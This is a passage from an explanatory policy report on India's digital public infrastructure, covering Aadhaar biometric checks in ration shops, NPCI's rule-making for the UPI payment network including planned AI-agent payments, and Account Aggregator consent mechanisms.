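The cancelled cards matter for the dispute over savings because the government spends less when it stops sending grain to a household, whether that household is real or fake. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman has said that India transferred more than $450 billion directly to beneficiaries over eight years and saved nearly $40 billion that might otherwise have been stolen, according to Biometric Update's *India transforming public finance with digital identity and biometrics*. A review by Muralidharan and colleagues examines an earlier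 official claim that the government saved $2.1 billion on food after removing 23 million duplicates.

Neither figure shows how many of the removed beneficiaries existed. To find out, someone has to visit a sample of households and compare their answers with the official records, as the economists did in Jharkhand. If the Jharkhand proportion held elsewhere and the households had similar entitlements, 88 rupees of every 100 "saved" by cancelling cards would have come from people with a right to the grain. It may not, since Jharkhand handled the change badly, but we can't tell from the national claims. Tech Policy Press' *Aadhaar's success story deserves a closer look* says that Indian researchers have questioned the claimed savings for more than a decade, with remarkably little effect on how the system is described abroad.

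The government has a better case with cooking gas. India subsidises a limited number of cylinders for households, and some were sold on the black market to businesses not entitled to the subsidy. The review describes economist Prabhat Barnwal's study of a reform that paid the subsidy into bank accounts linked to Aadhaar. Household purchases fell by 11 to 14 per cent where the reform was in force and recovered when the government unexpectedly withdrew it. After the withdrawal, black-market fuel prices dropped by 13 to 19 per cent, as one would expect if cylinders were being diverted again. The fall in purchases was concentrated among the biggest buyers, which suggests fake accounts more than poor families going without. Barnwal could not match sales records to individual households, so the total may hide some exclusion, but the reform clearly reduced fraud.

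That fits the distinction between the two kinds of theft. The main problem with gas was fake accounts, which an identity check is suited to removing. But in Jharkhand, most of the missing grain seems to have disappeared after real customers identified themselves.

### Why Andhra Pradesh did better

Biometric checks can work well for the people who depend on them. Between 2010 and 2012 the southern state of Andhra Pradesh introduced "Smartcards" to pay pensions and public-works wages. The cards typically carried a chip holding the owner's fingerprints, and did not depend on Aadhaar. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar again persuaded a government to randomize the order of the rollout, this time in eight districts with about 20 million rural inhabitants. They conducted nearly 16,000 household surveys and compared the sub-districts that got the cards first with those that waited two years.

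Workers in the early areas got their wages faster and spent less time collecting them. Leakage fell by about 41 per cent, so their earnings from the scheme rose by 24 per cent without the government spending more. Fewer people missed out on work or pensions as a result, and more than nine in ten of those who had used the cards preferred them.

Several differences in design could explain the contrast.

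| | Andhra Pradesh Smartcards | Jharkhand rations |
|---|---|---|
| Who hands over the benefit | A new agent working for a bank | The same dealer as before |
| Where the fingerprint check happens | Usually against the card, at the point of payment | In most shops, against a distant database |
| If the check fails | Fingerprints on paper, or a trusted official vouches for the person | A one-time password sent to a mobile phone |
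| What the state did with the records | Paid the money through the bank and its agent | Cut the dealers' supply of grain |

Before the Smartcard scheme, the local official who reported how much work people had done also handled their pay, and could invent work and pocket the wages. The scheme separated the two jobs, which probably explains much of the fall in leakage. Jharkhand, however, left the dealer in charge of the grain and gave the same dealer the machine that recorded its distribution.

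The fallback matters more for exclusion. Jharkhand's password was useless to anyone who had no phone or whose Aadhaar record listed an old number. Muralidharan and colleagues report that few ration customers had a reliable phone correctly linked to their account. In Andhra Pradesh, a person whose card failed could still get paid. After two years, about half of all payments in the early areas had moved to the new system, so people it had not yet reached kept using the old one.

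The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the states differed in all of these respects at once and one scheme paid cash while the other gave out grain. A later survey offers a partial check. Andhra Pradesh eventually put Aadhaar readers in its ration shops too, but it let village revenue officers, who are local government officials, authorise a transaction when the technology failed, and it did not try to purge suspected fakes during the switch. The review reports that in the state's Krishna district 2 per cent of beneficiaries said they had lost rations because of a technical failure, mostly for a short time, and that 70 per cent of ration customers thought the new system better while 28 per cent thought it worse. In Jharkhand, 64 per cent of surveyed customers in shops with online readers wanted the state to scrap the readers. Krishna is the richest district in Andhra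 Pradesh and the survey had no comparison group, but it suggests that fingerprint checks can work for food rations when an official can override them.

Letting officers override a failed fingerprint check can let fraud back in, since an officer who can vouch for a widow with worn fingerprints can also vouch for a cousin with a fake card. The harm depends on how many fake cards there are, and at most about 12 per cent of the cards that Jharkhand cancelled were fake. An occasional dishonest officer would have had to approve a great many fake cards to do as much damage as the cancellations did.

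### The Supreme Court and the duty to make exceptions

Opponents of Aadhaar took the government to court, chiefly on privacy grounds. During the hearings in 2018, UIDAI's chief executive presented figures showing that 12 per cent of checks for government services failed, up from 3.6 per cent in 2013, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*. In September the Supreme Court upheld most of the scheme by four votes to one. It ruled that the government could require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax, but private companies could not insist on it, and children could not lose benefits for not having a number.

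The majority accepted that a mandatory check risked excluding people, but found the claim of widespread exclusion unproven. It relied on fallback procedures to protect those at risk, and thought the legal duty to make exceptions was enough to justify the coded rule. The dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, thought that constitutional guarantees should not depend on whether a technology works, and doubted that shops would make those exceptions in practice.

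Under the Aadhaar Act, officials may not deny a benefit to an eligible person who has no Aadhaar number or fails the check, and must offer another means of identification. PIB's *UIDAI enabling multi modal authentication facilitating periodic updation and strengthening infrastructure* (2026) reports that a minister reminded parliament of this duty in March 2026. An official answer to the Parliament of India lists the alternatives: a check of name and address, a one-time password, a face or iris scan, or a QR code that works offline.

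Nobody systematically records how often ration shops use these alternatives or what happens to the customer, writes the researcher Sagari Gupta in Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis*. UIDAI's records show that a scan failed, but not whether the person then received grain. Local reports suggest that districts are still introducing the alternatives piecemeal. In June 2026 one district installed iris scanners in all 471 of its ration shops for people whose fingerprints fail, but the newspaper Punjabi Jagran warned anyone fitted with an eye lens since enrolling to update their Aadhaar record first. The district of Kushinagar in Uttar Pradesh began accepting phone passwords from elderly customers who failed both scans only in October 2026, eight years after the Supreme Court's ruling, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran.

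### Failure rates, face scans and the deadline of October 2026

Few people can now avoid the check. The central government says that 99.7 per cent of ration cards are linked to Aadhaar and 99.8 per cent of shops have an electronic device, according to Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*. In July 2025, members of parliament's Public Accounts Committee from several parties raised concerns that failed scans were excluding eligible people, and the committee called for a review of UIDAI, according to Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny*.

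Gupta puts the current failure rate at 6.5 per cent, or about 20.3 million failures in 312 million biometric checks a month across welfare, banking and other services. The figure counts failed attempts, so it doesn't support her reading that millions of people are denied access. Someone who fails twice and then succeeds adds two failures but still gets the grain. If failures were random, only about one person in 3,600 would fail three times in a row. But a bricklayer's worn fingerprint is likely to fail every time, so the share of people locked out must lie somewhere between one in 3,600 and 6.5 per cent.

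Surveys measure exclusion more directly. A 2019 national survey cited in the economists' review found that Aadhaar problems had excluded 1.5 per cent of people from rations, while other problems, such as missing paperwork or an uncooperative official, had excluded 3.2 per cent. The Aadhaar problems added to the older ones, and 1.5 per cent is a lot of people in a programme of this size. Across welfare services, homeless people were among those hit hardest by Aadhaar problems.

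UIDAI has promoted face recognition for people with worn fingerprints, and recorded about 1.3 billion face checks between October 2022 and March 2025, according to PIB's *UIDAI’s AI-Powered Aadhaar Face Authentication sees over 130.5 Crore transactions* (2025). Samachar Jagat's *Ration Card Rule* (2026) reports that Delhi plans to require both a QR code and a face scan for rations. Face scans should help a bricklayer whose fingerprints have worn down, but the scans still need a working connection to UIDAI and can't verify how much grain a person receives. In *Examining the legality of deploying facial recognition technologies in social welfare contexts*, the digital-rights group SFLC.in questions the legal basis for face scans in welfare and warns of documented racial, gender and caste bias.

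The central government has made the checks stricter. From 1 October 2026 it required biometric authentication for subsidised cooking gas. In *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, Burt (2026) argues that this ends any real choice about having an Aadhaar number. The government had also told states to verify every person listed on a ration card. Tamil Nadu began doing so in 2023 and had verified 96.21 per cent of its priority-card beneficiaries by late August, according to Prokerala's *Special fingerprint registration camp at Tamil Nadu ration shops today* (2026).

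The central government ordered a temporary halt to supplies for people who were still unverified, also from 1 October. The Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi reported that Tamil Nadu had told its officials to keep supplying every cardholder. The Aadhaar Act already entitled unverified people to prove their identity another way, but they needed an order from the state government to keep receiving grain.

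## India's UPI payment network and who sets its rules

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a company owned mostly by banks, writes many of the rules for the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the country's main network for instant payments between bank accounts. It also runs the computers that apply those rules. NPCI can change how hundreds of millions of people pay within a few months, but the limit it announced in 2020 on each payment app's share of transactions still does not apply to the two apps that exceed it.

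UPI started in 2016. It handles more transactions than any other retail fast-payment system in the world, according to a 2025 International Monetary Fund report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026). The latest count, in Prokerala's *Festive cheer* (2026), is 24.72 billion payments in November 2026, 21 per cent more than a year earlier. They were worth 31.13 trillion rupees in total, an average of about 1,260 rupees (roughly $13) each. UPI accounted for 86.7 per cent of the payment transactions that India's central bank counted in the first half of the year.

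### How a payment gets from one account to another

Suppose a customer buys vegetables for 200 rupees.

1. The customer opens an app such as PhonePe or Google Pay, scans the shop's QR code, enters the amount and types a secret PIN.
2. The app company is not a bank, so it sends the request through a partner bank to NPCI's central switch.
3. The switch looks up which bank holds the shopkeeper's account.
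4. The customer's bank receives the request from the switch, checks the PIN and takes 200 rupees from the account.
5. The shopkeeper's bank adds 200 rupees, and both sides see a confirmation within seconds. The banks settle what they owe one another later.

The app never holds the money, and customers can combine almost any app with almost any bank. NPCI counted 668 participating banks in April 2025. Every payment goes through the switch, so NPCI, like the operator of the loan gateway described earlier, can make a forbidden transaction fail.

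### Rules by contract

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which is the central bank, and the Indian Banks' Association set up the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) in 2008 as a not-for-profit company. Under the Payment and Settlement Systems Act 2007, nobody may run a payment system without the RBI's authorisation, and the RBI can give directions to those it authorises. The Act does not make NPCI a regulator. NPCI issues its rules as circulars, which bind banks and app companies because they agree to follow NPCI's rules when they join the network. An app company could in theory refuse and leave, but it would lose its UPI business.

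NPCI's circulars therefore affect people about as much as many statutes do, but get much less publicity. On NPCI's public list of UPI circulars, several entries have no title or text, only the advice "Please get in touch with your bank". Participants in the network do have a say through the UPI Steering Committee. NPCI's *Abridged Minutes of UPI Steering Committee Meeting held on 27th June 2025* (2025) record that members endorsed new features, including biometric authentication and higher limits for some merchants, and were reminded to comply with existing rules. Shopkeepers and customers who would have objected to a proposal may not have known about it.

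The RBI tends to be more open than NPCI. In a footnote to its directions on recurring payments, the RBI explains that it added a requirement about complaints because of feedback. Citron's worry about programmers who make policy without inviting comments applies more to NPCI's circulars than to the RBI's directions.

### The limits of 2025

Between 26 March and 12 April 2025, UPI was interrupted four times, the last time for five hours. Outlook Money's *NPCI Tightens UPI API Rules From August 1 After Repeated Outages* reports that NPCI traced the interruptions to excessive automated requests, especially for account balances and the status of earlier payments. A rule already limited banks to three status checks per payment, at least 90 seconds apart, but some banks had ignored it and kept sending requests, even about old payments.

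NPCI issued a circular on 21 May covering ten types of request, with effect from 1 August. The main changes were:

| Request | Limit from August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Balance check | 50 per app in any 24 hours, and only when the customer asks |
| List of accounts linked to a phone number | 25 per app per day |
| Status of a payment | Three within two hours, at least 90 seconds apart |
| Automatic payment, such as a subscription | Before 10 a.m., from 1 to 5 p.m., or after 9.30 p.m. |

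NPCI's limit of 50 balance checks a day per app was aimed at apps that checked balances in the background. Few customers check that often, and those who do can continue in a second app, according to Onmanorama's *New UPI rules effective from August 1* (2025). NPCI also required banks to show the balance after every payment, which gave customers one less reason to check it.

These limits are less automatic than they look because NPCI relied on promises, audits and sanctions to get companies to write the code. Kawale (2025) reports in *NPCI Steps Ups UPI Vigil to Prevent Disruptions* that NPCI's circular told banks and payment companies to moderate their own requests and reserved the option of imposing limits itself. Each company had to sign an undertaking by 31 August that its software restricted and queued requests correctly. According to Upstox, banks that connect merchants must also have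 their systems audited every year. A company that breaks the rules faces penalties, restricted access to UPI or a ban on signing up new users.

The network now carries about a third more payments than in May 2025. This growth is consistent with the limits working, but NPCI and the banks may also have added computing capacity, so it doesn't show how much the limits contributed.

NPCI dealt more bluntly with a common fraud that used "collect" requests, which let one person ask another for money, such as a share of a restaurant bill. The recipient approved the request by entering a PIN. Fraudsters sent these requests to strangers and told them that entering the PIN would bring in a refund or a prize, when it would send money out. In July 2025 NPCI told banks and apps to stop processing collect requests between individuals from 1 October, though merchants could continue to use them.

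This is a blocking rule with no override, and it inconvenienced honest users very little, because someone owed money for dinner can send a message or show a QR code. The rule certainly ended that version of the trick. Whether it reduced fraud overall depends on how many fraudsters switched to persuading victims to send money directly, which the network cannot easily distinguish from an ordinary payment.

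The RBI evidently still considers fraud a serious problem. Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) describes draft rules of 23 November that would let customers set their own payment limits, ask for a trusted person's approval of large transfers and use a "stop switch" to block outgoing payments. After public feedback on an earlier paper, the RBI dropped a proposed one-hour delay for certain large transfers. It is taking comments on the new draft until 14 December.

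### The 30 per cent cap

On 5 November 2020, NPCI announced that no app could start more than 30 per cent of UPI payments, measured over the preceding three months. PhonePe and Google Pay each had around 40 per cent at the time, and on the same day NPCI let WhatsApp, which had hundreds of millions of Indian users, begin offering payments. The cap responded to concern about concentration. If an app that starts nearly half of UPI payments fails, many people cannot pay through UPI until they set up another app.

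NPCI gave apps already above the cap until the end of 2022 to comply. In December 2022 it extended the deadline by two years, and in December 2024 by another two, to 31 December 2026. Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026) reported on 30 November that NPCI would probably postpone the deadline a third time, for a shorter period, but had not decided. NPCI might also raise the cap.

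An app that reaches the 30 per cent cap must stop signing up new users, but its existing users carry on as before, and the switch is not required to reject payments. The table shows the two apps' shares and two rough estimates of how long each would take to fall to the cap. The first assumes that the app's share keeps falling at the pace of the past two years. The second assumes that the app stops adding users and its volume stays constant while UPI as a whole grows by 21 per cent a year.

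| | Share, October 2024 | Share, October 2026 | Time to 30% at the recent pace | Time to 30% under a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% | Nearly 12 years | About 26 months |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% | About 8 months | About 4 months |

Existing users would probably pay more often each year, so a freeze would take longer than the last column shows. Google Pay may soon comply without any enforcement, but PhonePe is harder to bring under the cap. Even if the cap were raised to 40 per cent, PhonePe would still exceed it by about five percentage points.

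### Why NPCI has not enforced it

The difficulty is not technical, since NPCI can count the payments each app starts and publishes the totals. NPCI also has the means to act. The penalties it has threatened for companies that send too many balance checks include a ban on signing up new users.

A freeze on new users would cause much less disruption than the usual explanation for not enforcing the cap implies. Disruption would be a very good reason not to reject payments above the cap, which in October came to about 4.3 billion, or 17 per cent of UPI's volume. But a freeze would not affect those payments. It would inconvenience people who have not yet joined UPI and might want the app that their family already uses and can help them with. That inconvenience matters because PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, estimates that 600 million people in India have yet to join.

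PhonePe co-founder Rahul Chari, defending the company, told Business Standard that systemic risk was "a solved engineering problem" and that people could easily substitute one UPI app for another. If so, a newcomer whom PhonePe turned away would lose little by using a rival. Easy substitution also weakens the case for the cap, since PhonePe's customers could switch during an outage if they had a second app ready and the rivals could handle the extra traffic. The failures of spring 2025 were in the shared network, where a cap on apps would not have helped.

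A better argument for waiting is that UPI apps earn little from payments. In 2020 the government abolished the fee that merchants pay on UPI transactions, so a small company struggles to pay for finding customers. NPCI planned to bring the fee back on 15 October 2026 for certain merchant payments above 2,000 rupees, according to Hindustan Times' *UPI volumes will largely remain intact despite new MDR rollout* (2026). Two days before that date, it postponed the fee until after the Diwali holiday, as VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026) reports. Merchants were still not paying it at the end of November. If NPCI stopped PhonePe from adding users before the fee returned, it would send new users to companies with little income to serve them.

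NPCI's ownership is evidence against the view that the postponements are a sign of capture. The banks that own most of NPCI have their own payment apps, and one of its subsidiaries runs a competing app, BHIM. If NPCI's owners were bending the rule to suit themselves, they would have enforced the cap years ago. Still, PhonePe and Google Pay have gained from every postponement, and NPCI has never explained in any detail how it weighed their interests against the risk.

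NPCI seems more likely to have delayed the cap because it depends on the two apps than because they control its board. They start 77 per cent of payments and did much to make UPI popular, so NPCI cannot restrain them without risking its own growth. The limits on automated requests were easier to impose because everyone gained from a network that stayed up, and the end of collect requests removed the same feature from every app at once. Neither rule moved customers from one company to another, which the cap is meant to do. The network has also grown during each extension, so enforcing the cap at the next deadline would disrupt a larger network.

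### Payments by AI agents

UPI identifies a payer by a registered phone and a PIN, on the assumption that a person is holding the phone and typing the PIN. An AI agent that orders groceries needs another way to show that it has permission. Two existing features partly meet this need.

UPI Circle, which NPCI introduced in 2024, lets an account holder delegate payments to somebody else. At launch, the account holder could either approve each payment or let the other person spend up to 5,000 rupees at a time and 15,000 a month without approval. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025) explains that a later circular extended delegation to connected devices and software, which laid the foundation for agents to start, authenticate and complete payments on a user's behalf. Another feature, Reserve Pay, sets money aside for several later payments. According to Apetrei's *India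 prepares agentic AI payments on UPI* (2026), banks currently limit the reserved amount to about $105 for up to 90 days.

NPCI has designed a Unified Agentic Protocol on top of these features. It would register and verify each agent, let customers set rules for when and how much the agent may pay, and keep an audit trail. NPCI intended to launch it at a conference in Mumbai on 10 September 2026, but told the industry the night before that it would not. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reports that the protocol still needs clearance from the RBI, which regulates NPCI, and that open questions include how to protect users and who is liable when an agent goes wrong.

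Agents are using the network despite the delay. In June 2026 the payments company Pine Labs launched a protocol called P3P, which lets a customer authorise an agent once, after which the agent pays without further approval. *Pine Labs’ AI Agentic Payment Protocol for UPI* (2026) names the first service to use it, a digital gold platform called Gullak, whose customers can have an agent buy gold when the price reaches a target. P3P extends UPI's mandates, the standing permissions used for subscriptions. The RBI's proposed stop switch would block new mandates but let ongoing recurring ones continue. Unless the final rules specify how to treat an agent's mandate, a misbehaving agent may still be able to spend after the customer uses the switch.

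Spending limits cap a loss but do not determine who bears it. Suppose a customer reserves 9,000 rupees for groceries and the agent, misled by a fake listing, spends 6,000 of it on rice that never arrives. The agent had permission, the amount was within the limit and the money reached the intended account, so neither the switch nor the bank had grounds to reject the payment.

The RBI's rules on failed payments would not help the customer, because this payment succeeded. Those rules require banks to return money that left an account without completing the payment, within one or five days depending on the type of transaction, and to pay 100 rupees for each day of delay (Rao, 2026, *UPI payment failed but money deducted*). Protection against unauthorised payments does not fit neatly either, because the customer authorised the agent but not this purchase.

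Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) argues that giving customers more controls should not relieve banks of the duty to prevent fraud and compensate victims. For agents, the bank would therefore pay first, then try to recover the money from the agent's developer or the merchant. NPCI plans its own liability framework but has not disclosed who would pay under it.

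## Account Aggregators and consent managers

India regulates the sharing of financial records, as it does payments, through an intermediary. A licensed company called an Account Aggregator works much like the loan gateway described earlier. With a person's permission, and only then, it passes their records from the institutions that hold them to those that request them. India is now extending the idea to other personal data through companies called consent managers. A related design, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), would apply it to AI training.

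The Reserve Bank of India (2025) sets the rules for aggregators. An aggregator must be a company with at least 20 million rupees (about $200,000) of its own funds. It may not run any other business, store customers' financial information, or ask for their bank passwords. Only institutions supervised by a financial regulator can receive data through it.

### One loan application

Suppose a borrower asks a lender for 100,000 rupees, and the lender wants to see six months of statements from the borrower's bank.

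1. The lender sends an aggregator a request that lists the data it wants, the purpose and the dates.
2. The aggregator shows the request to the borrower in its own application. The borrower chooses which accounts to share and approves or rejects the request, and the lender takes no part in this step.
3. If the borrower approves, the aggregator creates a consent artefact and signs it digitally.
4. The lender cites the artefact to ask for the statements, and the aggregator forwards the request to the bank.
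5. The bank checks that the consent is valid, that the request fits its dates and permitted use, and that the aggregator is genuine. It then signs the statements, encrypts them and sends them back.
6. The aggregator confirms the lender's identity and passes on the encrypted file, which the lender decrypts.

The industry alliance Sahamati publishes a sample artefact for such a loan in *Consent Artefact*. The table lists its main terms and what makes the lender comply with each.

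| Term | In the sample | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Code 103, processing a loan application | Software can check the code, but only law and contract govern the real use |
| Data types | Profile, account summary and transactions | The bank releases nothing else |
| Period covered | 1 June to 1 December 2019 | The bank releases nothing older or newer |
| Frequency | One retrieval | The bank can refuse a second request |
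| Expiry | 20 days after the consent starts | The bank can refuse a later request |
| Retention | 15 days | The lender's own software, backed by law and contract |

The technical specification allows finer control than this sample uses. For example, *RBI AA Swagger*, a copy posted online by itsbalamurali (2019), includes a filter that could limit the data to transactions above 20,000 rupees. It also has a "view" mode as an alternative to "store", though once the data arrives, only the lender's software can prevent storage.

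The aggregator cannot read the statements because the lender and the bank agree on a secret key for each session. They use a version of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which works even when a third party relays every message. In a toy example, both sides start with the public numbers 5 and 23. The lender picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The bank picks 15 and sends the remainder for 5¹⁵, which is 19. The lender then works out the remainder for 19⁶, and the bank works out the remainder for 8¹⁵. Both get 2, which becomes the key.

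The aggregator has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19 but neither secret number. It could find the secret numbers by trial and error here, but real systems use numbers too large for that. SCC Online, a legal publisher, calls aggregators "blind conduits" for this reason. The bank still needs proof that the 8 came from the lender, because an aggregator that secretly substituted its own number could read the file.

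### After the lender decrypts the file

As with the loan gateway, no technical control restricts what the lender does with the statements once it has them. The Reserve Bank of India forbids the lender to use or disclose them except as the artefact allows, and Sahamati's code of conduct binds its members to more detailed commitments. If the lender breaks these rules, the bank's log still shows one valid request, and a borrower who doesn't know about the misuse can't complain about it. The artefact also has no separate field for what the lender calculates from the statements, such as an average balance or a risk score, and these results may be all the lender wants to keep.

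Withdrawal has the same limit. An aggregator must let customers revoke a consent, or part of one, and must then send the bank a fresh artefact so that later requests fail. In the loan example, the lender retrieves the data only once, so revoking the consent afterwards does not affect the data it already holds. Withdrawal is much more useful for a recurring consent, such as one that lets a lender watch the borrower's account until the loan is repaid.

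Even so, aggregators are a large improvement on some of the methods they replace. Some lenders used to get statements by "scraping" net banking, which typically meant that the borrower handed over login details or logged in through the lender's software. Others collected text messages and emails from borrowers' phones. No bank checked which months or accounts the borrower had agreed to share under either method. According to a technology supplier quoted in Sahamati's *Credit Reimagined*, scraping once provided 40 per cent of the bank statements used in retail lending and now provides 16 per cent. Aggregators provide 37 per cent, and the rest arrive as PDFs or scanned pages. If these rough figures are close to correct, many borrowers now expose less data than they used to.

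The PDFs still in use also serve as a fallback. Lenders told Sahamati that they sometimes struggle to find a customer's main bank account because the customer has several mobile numbers. If the aggregator can't match a borrower, the borrower can usually send a PDF instead, so this failure is much less serious than a rejected fingerprint in a ration shop.

### What the adoption figures measure

The network opened to the public in September 2021 and has grown quickly. The institutional and account figures below come from the Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework*, which takes them from Sahamati. The consent total comes from Sahamati's newsletter, *Varta* (2026).

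| | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Registered aggregators | 31 March 2026 | 17 |
| Institutions supplying data | 31 March 2026 | 179 |
| Institutions receiving data | 31 March 2026 | 989 |
| Accounts linked by customers | 31 March 2026 | 284.6 million |
| Consents since launch | January 2026 | More than 390 million |
| Loans reported by 16 lenders | April to September 2025 | 9.6 million |
| Loans estimated for all lenders | April to September 2025 | 15.1 million |

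In January 2026, about 263 million accounts were linked, but Sahamati counted between 40 and 50 million customers who had used a financial service through an aggregator. Press reports of 225 million "users" a month earlier probably referred to accounts.

The loan estimate is also uncertain. The 16 lenders that answered Sahamati's survey accounted for 63.6 per cent of lending consents, so Sahamati divided their 9.6 million loans by 0.636 to estimate the total. This assumes the other lenders turn consents into loans equally often. Lenders that use the system heavily and volunteer for a survey may well turn more of their consents into loans, in which case the true total is lower. By this estimate, aggregators played a part in 10.8 per cent of all loans in those six months and 7.7 per cent of the money lent. Some of these borrowers would have received a loan anyway by sending their financial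 records as a PDF.

In a separate poll, 17 of 19 lenders said that aggregators had moderately or significantly improved their ability to judge whether a borrower would repay. But the total number of consents doesn't distinguish borrowers who understood the terms of the artefact from those who tapped "approve" without looking.

The fulfilment rate, the share of consent requests that succeed, has risen from 35–40 per cent to 65–70 per cent. Sahamati presents the rise as better performance, and much of it probably is, since requests can fail because of a wrong phone number or a slow bank server. But the rate mixes those failures with deliberate refusals, so it could rise because the technology improved or because fewer people were saying no. Separate counts of refusals and of consents withdrawn before expiry would be much better evidence of whether people are making choices.

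### The State Bank of India's criticism

In December 2025 Ashwini Kumar Tewari, a managing director of the State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, publicly questioned whether customers' consent meant much. Outlook Business' *SBI MD Flags Concerns on Account Aggregator's Single Consent Mechanism* (2025) reports his complaint that companies rely on a single consent for loans, wealth management and opening accounts. "Nobody understands the fine print," he said. He urged the industry to build safeguards before the authorities imposed a ban, as they had on online games played for money.

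Within days, Sahamati responded with its *Official Statement on the Account Aggregator Consent Mechanism* (2025). It welcomed the remarks and did not dispute that customers skip the fine print. It described the network as "consent-first" and promised to discuss further guardrails with its members.

Tewari's first charge is wrong under the written rules. Sahamati's code of conduct requires each consent to have a single purpose, according to Srikanta's *Fair Use Explained*, a Sahamati presentation. A lender that wants to assess a loan and later monitor the borrower's account needs two consents. But the code also forbids companies to reuse budgeting data to sell products, or to add privacy terms that override what the customer approved. Industry bodies seldom ban practices that don't occur, so these bans lend his complaint some support.

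Tewari offered no figures, and his bank has an interest because aggregators reduce the advantage a bank gets from knowing far more about its own depositors than rival lenders do. Non-bank lenders account for 92.7 per cent of aggregator use in retail lending. But the State Bank of India is also one of the network's most active members. Tewari's second charge, that people don't read what they approve, doesn't depend on his motives.

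### Fair Use templates

Sahamati's main response to over-collection is a set of "Fair Use" templates, which it had begun publishing before Tewari spoke. Each fixes the purpose code for one kind of service and sets upper limits on the other terms. The template for budgeting apps lets a company see up to 13 months of a customer's bank transactions and retrieve the customer's data up to 45 times a month. The consent can last a year, so one approval allows up to 540 retrievals.

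Srikanta explains that 31 of the 45 retrievals are for a daily refresh, and the rest allow for faulty data and for old investment records that arrive in two-year batches. For wealth management, members of the council that wrote the template answered a poll and settled on 22 retrievals a month, one for each day the markets are open, and added nine for the investment records.

The aggregators agreed to apply the templates automatically from June 2025 and to block any request that exceeds them. Banks can choose to run a second check. This usefully replaces a promise of good behaviour with a rule enforced in code. If a budgeting app asks for five years of bank transactions, the aggregator should now block the request before the customer sees it.

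The stated purpose of a request is still hard to check. Sahamati's template library uses code 104 for monitoring a borrower's account, collecting overdue payments, checking employees' investments and measuring whether a government scheme works. Software cannot distinguish these uses from the code alone, so the templates add their own identifiers and standard wording for the customer to read. But the company requesting the data still chooses the template. A lender could request data under the budgeting template, which allows 45 retrievals a month, and use it to decide on loans. The code of conduct forbids this, but an aggregator cannot detect it from the request, which fits the template.

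Capture is also a risk, because the people deciding how much data is enough are mostly those who want it. Companies that use the data wrote the templates through councils for each industry, and a Sahamati committee and its governing council then approved them. The companies' expertise is an advantage, since an outsider might not know about the two-year batches.

Aggregators have commercial reasons to enforce the limits leniently, since they compete for the business of the institutions they are supposed to restrict. Five lenders accounted for 62.9 per cent of lending consents between April and September 2025. An aggregator that blocked a request from one of the five could lose that lender to any of 16 rivals, unless the rivals all blocked the same request.

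### The 22.5 per cent fall in data requests

In its January 2026 newsletter, Sahamati reported a 22.5 per cent fall in monthly data retrievals while the number of consents kept growing. It called the fall "a direct result" of the forums that shape the Fair Use standards. If the 287 million data shares it reported for the month already reflect the fall, the earlier total was about 370 million.

The explanation is plausible because the aggregators had been blocking excessive requests for several months, and effective limits would reduce retrievals even as consents rose. But the newsletter does not name the months it compares or separate lending from other services. Companies might also have cut retrievals to save money, or a few large apps might have changed how often they refresh data. Comparing services that gained a limit with services that had none would help show whether the limits caused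 the fall.

A real fall could also do little for privacy. Some of the rules target duplicates, such as the one that forbids a company to repeat a successful request to a securities depository on the same day. A company learns nothing new by downloading the same record twice. Removing duplicates reduces the load on servers, as NPCI's limits on balance checks did for UPI, but it protects customers only by leaving fewer copies that could leak. To show a gain in privacy, Sahamati would need to report how many months of data, or how many accounts, companies see per customer.

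### Consent managers beyond finance

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 extends the use of consent intermediaries beyond finance. It defines a consent manager as a person registered with the Data Protection Board who acts as a single point of contact for consent (India Code, 2023). For example, a patient could use one to let a hospital send test results to an insurer, and to review or withdraw that permission alongside dozens of others.

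Clyde & Co's *Decrypting India's Data Protection Regime* (2025) sets out the duties of a consent manager. The manager must be unable to read the data that passes through its platform. It must record each consent a person gives, refuses or withdraws, along with the notice the person saw, and keep these records for at least seven years. It cannot subcontract its obligations, and it must act in a fiduciary capacity, which means putting the person's interests first.

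| | Account Aggregator | Consent manager |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Financial records | Digital personal data generally |
| Supervisor | Reserve Bank of India | Data Protection Board |
| Minimum funds | 20 million rupees | 20 million rupees |
| Must companies use it? | Institutions in the network must answer a valid request | No, a company may ask people for consent directly |
| Stage reached | 17 registered by March 2026 | Applications open since November 2026 |

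Consent managers are limited in what they can enforce, as the fourth row shows. A shopping app that prefers its own consent screen can keep it, and a person's dashboard will then omit that app. Aggregators spread partly because lenders wanted the data they carried, and the RBI required participating lenders to share data in return. A shopping app, by contrast, already has its customers' data and gains little from making consent easier to withdraw.

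The Act's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than Sahamati's voluntary arrangements. A consent manager must avoid conflicts with the companies it serves, including through its founders and senior managers, and must publish who owns and runs it. It needs the Board's approval before control of the business changes. These rules should prevent a large retailer from quietly owning the service that asks the retailer's customers for consent. They do less about the incentives created by fees. If companies pay for each consent, even an independent consent manager earns more when people approve.

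The Board can impose a penalty of up to 2.5 billion rupees on a consent manager that fails to take reasonable security measures. This is 125 times the minimum net worth, so a company near the minimum could not pay it and may not be deterred by it. DSCI's *FAQs on Data Protection Board* says the Board can also suspend or cancel a registration after a hearing, which is probably a stronger threat to such companies.

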